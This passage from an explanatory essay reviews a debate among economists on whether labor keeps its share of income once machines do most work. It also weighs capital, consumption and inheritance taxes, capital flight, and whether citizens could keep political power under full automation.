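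Standard growth models tend to miss both effects. They usually assume that people split their budgets the same way at every income, and that giving up one unit of consumption always yields one unit of new capital. Under these assumptions, labor can keep a high share of income only if it stays necessary for making machines as well as for producing what consumers want. Trammell considers a case where robots can build robots without human help but concerts still need people. Capital can then grow very fast while the value of each robot keeps falling relative to a concert ticket.

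### Why Trammell still expects the share to fall

Trammell doubts that human work would be the only thing left scarce. The best beaches, historical artifacts, natural resources and anything under patent will stay scarce too. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

Other goods stay valuable because people use them to compete. If a firm's sales depend on its share of all advertising, then doubling everyone's advertising halves the value of each ad, and total spending on ads stays constant relative to spending on labor. That would keep labor's share below 100% without pushing it to zero. In a war that the bigger army is almost certain to win, an extra weapon might keep its full value as arsenals grow, so military spending could take up an ever larger part of income. Some people may also never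 have enough of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life, or new happy artificial minds for a philanthropist who wants to maximize happiness.

He also points out that enjoying human work takes time. Suppose L is the fraction of your time you spend on human services, N is the quality of machine-made experiences, and

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L.

If N is 2, you stop using human services once K passes about 0.7, even if they are free. Trammell compares them to a slow, bumpy horse, which few people would ride today at any price. In this case, wages could fall to zero, along with their share of income.

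This argument is weaker against Imas's example of a doctor than against a singer, because a patient has to hear the diagnosis anyway, and hearing it from a person needn't take longer. The formula also values the first hour with other people no more than the last, so the choice is all or nothing. If the first hour mattered most, people would keep some human services, though they can also get company from friends for free.

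Trammell's most important argument is that new goods keep appearing. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that people can only use so many horses, yurts and cheeses, while songs always require a singer. They might predict that singers would eventually earn all the income. A thousand years later, singers still earn almost none of the income, because people invented cars, smartphones and many other goods that no number of horses could replace.

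His model can include this if inventions raise the ceiling on utility from machine-made goods. Let that utility be N(1 − e^−K/N), where N is now the ceiling, and keep L at 1. With K at 100, labor gets 99 percent of income when N is 10 and 1 percent when N is 100. If N and K keep growing together, the wage stays constant in machine-made goods while labor's share goes to zero. Labor's share therefore depends almost entirely on whether invention keeps pace with production.

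Coca-Cola shows how new varieties can crowd out even a well-loved product. The company controls how much of its original cola it sells, which Trammell considers a better position than labor's. Yet its share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, as competitors invented other drinks. Trammell grants that human labor may not be crowded out in this way. People pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and perhaps no invention would ever tempt them away from human athletes.

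A 2023 study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which Trammell cites, provides more direct evidence. It covers 362 kinds of goods in the United States and allows for both effects that could protect labor. Hubmer found that capital goods had become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and that richer people spend a larger part of their budgets on goods whose supply chains use a lot of labor. The labor share fell anyway, because technology made capital useful in more ways. This is the strongest evidence on Trammell's side, since new technology outweighed people's tastes in a modern economy. But the machines of that period still needed workers, so the study can't show what people would buy once machines could work without them.

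Trammell's last argument is that the people who save most will end up with most of the money, so their tastes will shape most of market demand. Someone who wants to settle other star systems always has a use for more machines, and so has more reason to keep saving than someone who loves human services but soon has enough of everything else. In the long run, the labor share of the whole economy approaches the labor share of the bigger saver's spending, which is close to zero. Status-seeking could have the same effect if the rich compete over the size of their fortunes instead of their human staff, and Trammell writes that two such rivals would be enough in principle.

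In the June interview, Imas answered that once people have plenty of capital, its return will fall and the rich will consume more. Trammell replied that robot prices can fall as the supply of robots grows, which partly supports Imas. If one robot turns into a hundred by next year but each is worth far less, the investor may gain little. But a lower return doesn't deter someone who wants the robots themselves. Imas also suggested that people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so evolution might strengthen the preference. Trammell thought this might not matter much if the rich could live forever.

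### What evidence could settle it

The two economists agreed in June on more than their essays suggest. Both expect machines to eventually run the entire supply chain for some goods. Trammell said that no good has reached that point yet, and that the capital share of computers and electronics is still only about 50 percent across their whole supply chain. Both also think that fully automating such goods could raise or lower labor's share of total income, depending on how quickly people find new uses for capital.

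Trammell's central prediction is that human-intrinsic goods will remain a small part of spending, "though it could go either way". Imas declined to forecast. He prefers to work out what would have to be true for each outcome and then collect the data that would distinguish them. He recalled that David Ricardo, writing around 1820, correctly foresaw that machines would take over the jobs of his time but did not foresee that people would spend the savings on services. Imas said the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was higher in 2026 than in any other year on record except 2000.

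Most of those data don't exist. Imas said that for most of the economy, economists don't know how strongly consumers respond to lower prices, and that they don't properly track which jobs are appearing and disappearing. He considers O*NET, the main American database of the tasks in each job, low in quality and seldom updated. To measure the relational sector, he would ask people what they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and for the same service with a human doing one of the tasks. Patel pointed out that nobody can run such a survey on goods that don't exist yet, and Imas agreed.

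Computing offers some evidence, but it is mixed. Patel cited a finding by the Stanford economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, although the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold. Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law is that "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". By June 2026, however, Patel said that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available. New uses created by AI had raised demand for computing faster than chipmakers could meet it.

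Estimates of the American labor share depend on what economists count. Employees' pay and benefits are roughly half of gross domestic income, but that measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. Patel uses about 60 percent as labor's usual share. For business outside farming, the 44 percent capital share leaves 56 percent for labor.

Economists also disagree about whether labor's share of income has fallen in recent decades. Imas said that accounting rules have changed considerably over the past 30 to 40 years, and he cited a paper, apparently by the economist Andrew Atkeson, that found no fall when the rules were held constant. One such change was to count firms' spending on software and research as investment instead of a running cost, which raised measured profits but not wages.

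Even a perfectly measured decline in labor's share would not show whether wages will keep a large share of income. Imas said in June that researchers could find barely any effect of AI on American employment, so AI replacing workers is unlikely to explain much of any decline so far. A fall to 50 percent would fit both Albrecht's Scenario B and his Scenario C, and in Trammell's example labor's share drops to 9 percent before it climbs to 99. A stable share would not refute Trammell either, because today's machines still need workers. Better evidence will come from the first goods that machines make without human help, and from whether total spending on them rises or falls as they get cheaper.

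## Whether taxing capital would limit inequality

Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality of power as well as income. If equal incomes were the only aim, they write, the state might as well own all the capital, let competing AI systems run it, and share out the proceeds. In their view, the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is to keep "real power" in many hands. They therefore want to redistribute capital itself through a steeply progressive global tax.

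### Whether inequality would matter

Ben Thompson doubts that inequality would be a problem. He writes in Stratechery that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it may not matter who owns the robots. He thinks the remaining complaint is envy, which he doesn't consider a good reason for "authoritarian capital controls". Patel had argued that inequality on this scale would be hard to justify even if everyone had a real income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz replies that he would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, and an end to aging, even if other people owned galaxies.

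Cheap goods would not be enough, because someone with no wages or capital can't buy anything. Mowshowitz therefore supports some redistribution, but expects a very small tax to pay for it. If output per person grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of output would give everyone today's average income. Only a cap on the largest fortunes would require the steep taxes that Trammell and Patel propose.

Concern about power is a better reason for a cap than envy, and Mowshowitz accepts it. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't turn their money into political influence but now says that some do. Influence over elections or armies depends on relative wealth, so making everyone comfortable doesn't remove this problem.

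### What the authors propose

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in some ways. They argue that the state will no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of their earnings, and that people already see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less just than inequality from wages. Mowshowitz replies that incentives would still matter, because whoever directs the robots would direct them differently under a heavy tax.

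The tax has to be progressive because a flat one would only slow the divergence. In the earlier example, an owner who saves 90 percent of a 10 percent return ends the century with 110 times as much as one who saves 40 percent. If both pay half their capital income in tax, the first still ends with 11 times as much. To hold the ratio between their fortunes constant, the state would have to take about 56 percent of the first owner's capital income and none of the second's. The first owner would then save 90 percent of an after-tax return of 4.4 percent, so both fortunes would grow by 4 percent a year.

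Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. About half of inherited wealth is money people had meant to spend before they died, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than other capital taxes. Mowshowitz expects that the very rich would no longer die, so there would be no inheritances to tax. Trusts and foundations can also hold wealth indefinitely without anyone inheriting it.

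Trammell and Patel also suggest giving small savers better returns, by letting banks invest deposits more freely and by making it easier for fast-growing companies to go public or harder for them to stay private. They mention an extreme version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. Better access would narrow the gap in returns between small and large savers, but not the differences in saving.

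A minimum spending rule would limit saving directly. An owner who earns a 10 percent return and has to spend 6 percent of her fortune each year can grow it by at most 4 percent. Trammell and Patel admit that this is a clumsy 100 percent tax on saving above a limit, and that owners might pass off investments such as research as spending. Mowshowitz thinks it would cause colossal waste. Trammell and Patel add that a maximum spending rate might also be needed to stop poorer families from using up the assets they and their heirs will have to live on.

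### Why taxing natural resources is not enough

A tax on land or minerals avoids two of the main drawbacks of taxing capital. It doesn't reduce the amount of land, and landlords can't move their land abroad. But if a field earns $1,000 a year in rent and the tax is more than $1,000, nobody will want to own it. Revenue therefore can't exceed the income that natural resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at no more than 5 percent of total income.

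Governments could raise more today by taxing urban land, which is valuable mostly because it is near other people. In Patel's June 2026 interview, Alex Imas said that if that value declined, a land tax would raise too little to fund the programs they were discussing. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to earn nearly all income eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but that could take a long time.

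These limits matter more for capping fortunes than for preventing poverty. If output per person grew a hundredfold, sharing 5 percent of it equally would give everyone five times today's average income, but the other 95 percent would still be divided as unequally as before.

### Why capital could leave more easily

People care more about where they live than about where their capital is. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments tax capital income less than wages, and they expect the problem to get worse.

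Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but reinvests all her returns in the other country. Once her total capital has grown by half, from two units to three, she has one unit in the country that raised its tax and two in the other. With continuous reinvestment, this takes about eight years at 5 percent interest and under half a year at 100 percent. (Trammell and Patel give rougher figures of a decade and a year.) Depreciation speeds up the shift. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and she replaces them in the other country, the ratio reaches two to one in about 14 months even if her total doesn't grow.

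Today a factory also needs workers with the right skills, which limits where it can be built. Automated factories could operate in empty deserts, in international waters or in space.

A tax on residents' worldwide wealth would depend on where owners live rather than where their machines are, but it works only if other countries report what those residents own there. The United States obtained such reports from Switzerland after passing a law in 2010 that put a 30 percent tax on payments from America to uncooperative foreign banks. Tax havens are vulnerable to this pressure because their economies are small, but if capital drove growth, a haven could outgrow the countries pressuring it. At a 20 percent return, a haven that started with almost no capital would hold half the world's capital after about three and a half years if owners everywhere sent all their returns there.

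Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce. Mowshowitz is more confident about taxes on Earth, because major powers can restrict capital movements and impose their will on weaker countries, but he doesn't see how anyone could collect a tax on a distant galaxy.

### The cost to growth

Even a worldwide tax would discourage saving. The economist Tom Holden, whom Tyler Cowen quotes on Marginal Revolution, objects that the lost saving would do much more damage in an automated economy. Today a capital tax makes a country poorer than it would otherwise be, but growth eventually returns to the pace set by technology. When capital is essentially the only input, the tax lowers the growth rate itself.

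Suppose people have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of their consumption adds the same satisfaction. When capital drives growth, the growth rate is then roughly the after-tax return minus impatience, the return people need before they will put off spending. If the return is 20 percent and impatience is 3 percent, the economy grows by 17 percent a year. A 30 percent tax on capital income reduces the after-tax return to 14 percent and growth to 11 percent. After 20 years, output is 8 times its starting level instead of 23 times. The taxed economy takes another ten years to reach 23 times its starting level, and the delay grows over time.

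A constant, flat tax on consumption doesn't reduce the return to saving. If the rate is 25 percent, $125 buys $100 worth of goods. Invested for a year at 20 percent, the $125 becomes $150 and buys $120 worth, so the saver still earns the full 20 percent. With the capital income tax, the saver earns only 14 percent.

Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would be much less efficient than it is today, but they would still tax it. On 3 January 2026 they added a note agreeing that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, avoids this inefficiency in the simplest model of capital-driven growth. But they pointed out that it still lets ownership concentrate completely. An owner who reinvests nearly everything pays almost no tax, and her fortune keeps growing faster than the others.

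In a footnote, Trammell and Patel also say that taxing consumption would slow growth about as much as taxing capital. This may be true if the rate rises with spending, because people who save now to spend more later would face a higher rate. It is not true of a flat tax that people expect to stay constant. Holden is therefore right if the goal is to equalize what people consume, but his tax does little to limit the power that comes from unspent wealth.

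### Who would bear the tax

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for a capital tax during the long period when labor still matters. His argument is about tax incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of a tax rather than who hands over the money. Suppose savers will supply any amount of capital at a 4 percent return and none below that. If machines also lose 6 percent of their value each year, firms pay 10 percent of a machine's value each year to use it. With a 20 percent tax on the return, savers need 5 percent before tax to keep 4, so firms have to pay 11 percent, a tenth more than before.

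When a tax raises the cost of capital, competitive firms have no spare profit to cover the increase, so wages fall. They fall by roughly the percentage rise in capital's cost times the capital share divided by the labor share. If capital's share is one third, a 10 percent rise in its cost lowers wages by about 5 percent. If the share is 60 percent, the same rise lowers them by about 15 percent. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, because savers can still spend their money instead of investing it.

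A tax on capital also shrinks the capital stock more when capital can more easily replace labor. Starting from a capital share of one third, the same tax shrinks the stock by about 7 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by about a quarter if it is 2. Albrecht concludes that the conditions that let capital accumulate explosively also make taxing it ineffective.

His calculation leaves out what workers receive from the revenue. With an elasticity of 2, wages fall by about 2.9 units for every 100 units of original output, and the tax raises about 2.5. If workers got all the revenue, they would recover most of their loss but still be slightly worse off on average.

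It also describes a steady state, in which capital has stopped growing relative to labor and savers earn only the return they require. Capital-driven growth has no such steady state. In the earlier example, owners who require a return of only 3 percent earn 20 percent, and the tax reduces this to 14 percent. They keep investing, though more slowly, and they can't pass the tax on to workers because technology fixes the return before tax. Albrecht's objection is therefore a good reason not to introduce the tax too early, but Holden's is more important after full automation.

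### Taxing what people spend

In a post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen suggests other taxes, on homes in good locations, luxuries such as yachts and paintings, and health care. He expects health care to take up a much larger share of people's spending, and most patients will still buy it close to home. These taxes could raise a lot of money, but a tax on health care would also fall on people with little wealth, and none of the taxes would reach an owner who reinvests everything. Mowshowitz adds that they would tax people but not AI systems, which would speed up humanity's loss of influence.

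Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out which taxes would be best as automation advances. They show that as labor's share of income falls toward zero, so does the most a labor tax can raise as a share of output. If hours worked respond to after-tax pay with an elasticity of 0.5, a labor tax can raise at most 50 percent of output when capital's share of income is one third, but less than 10 percent when capital's share is 90 percent.

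Trammell and Patel recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. Suppose one person's wealth would let her consume 90 units a year and another's would let him consume 10. If a 100 percent consumption tax funds equal transfers to both, they consume 70 and 30. At a rate of 400 percent, they consume 58 and 42. An unexpected consumption tax also works as a levy on existing wealth, since money people have already saved buys less. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also finds that a consumption tax reduces inequality of after-tax income when it funds a universal basic income, but increases it when the government uses the revenue to subsidize AI or investment.

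In practice, very high consumption taxes would encourage people to evade them and to produce more for themselves at home. Once these taxes reach their limit, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile even though it slows growth. They also favor taxing rents, meaning returns above what owners need to keep investing. Rents include monopoly profits and income from land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets, so they could exceed the 5 percent that Trammell and Patel attribute to natural resources.

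By June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed wealth taxes and OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed tax cuts for workers (Fortune, 2026). Others suggested taxing computing power or tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, because taxing the computing power that firms use discourages investment.

They reach a different conclusion for a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest almost everything. A consumption tax then raises very little, so the government has to tax capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the capital each year. When people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later and capital returns 20 percent, the best rate is 11 percent, which slows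 growth from 20 percent to about 7 percent. This stage closely resembles the future that Trammell and Patel describe, so the case for a consumption tax weakens as wealth passes to the people who save most.

Weinzierl (2025) argues in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that the slower growth from taxing capital would be a minor problem amid abundance. He adds that most countries already tax profits and dividends, perhaps because this makes the economic system more legitimate in people's eyes.

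### Buying shares for everyone

In the June interview with Patel, Trammell treated what to tax and what to hand out as separate questions. A government could raise money with a broad tax, such as one on consumption, buy shares in companies like Anthropic, and give them to everyone. He thought this would probably be better than seizing shares in a company that happens to be famous. Patel worried that a wealth tax would start low and gradually rise, as the American income tax did, and that investors would invest less because they expected this.

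Imas compared shares with a universal basic income. He said that people who can't earn wages and live on a government check depend on whoever is in power, while shareholders own property. But shares take time to pay off, and the government has to choose which ones to buy. Patel gave the example of Anthropic becoming worthless while an unknown robotics company takes over the market. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would help from the day it became law, but a later government could abolish it.

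Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholding as a kind of insurance, because shares would pay most if wages and the tax revenue from them collapsed. But distributing shares once would not keep ownership equal for long. Some people would sell their shares and others would reinvest every dividend, so the government would have to keep buying and distributing more.

### Whether voters could still impose it

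All these policies need a government that answers to people who no longer have economic importance. One theory is that democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize. On this view, workers would lose their political power as their labor lost its value, and a ruler with a robot army could put down a revolt without popular support.

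Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to disrupt. People whom the economy doesn't need may still be able to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses, and AI may give more people this ability. They think that, with some imagination, a society could give its citizens enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to cause a catastrophe, though they don't explain how. They compare this power to physical fitness, which used to be a byproduct of work and which people now maintain at the gym.

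Kulveit finds this unconvincing. In his comment on the essay, he argues that states depend on people for more than production, because people also do the government's thinking, serve in its police and armies, and can revolt. He expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as labor's share of income falls. A virus would be a poor threat against a state that runs on machines, because it mostly harms people. If it did work, the state would have a strong reason to control or shrink its population. He also expects AI to detect dissent before it can organize.

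His point about viruses is weaker if human owners are still in charge, as Trammell and Patel assume, because a virus could kill them too. But those owners would have the same reason to disarm everyone else, and better tools to do it. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit that people would lose their leverage. If voters did keep control, he expects they would redistribute on a massive scale. Otherwise, people without capital would depend on the charity of whoever had taken over.
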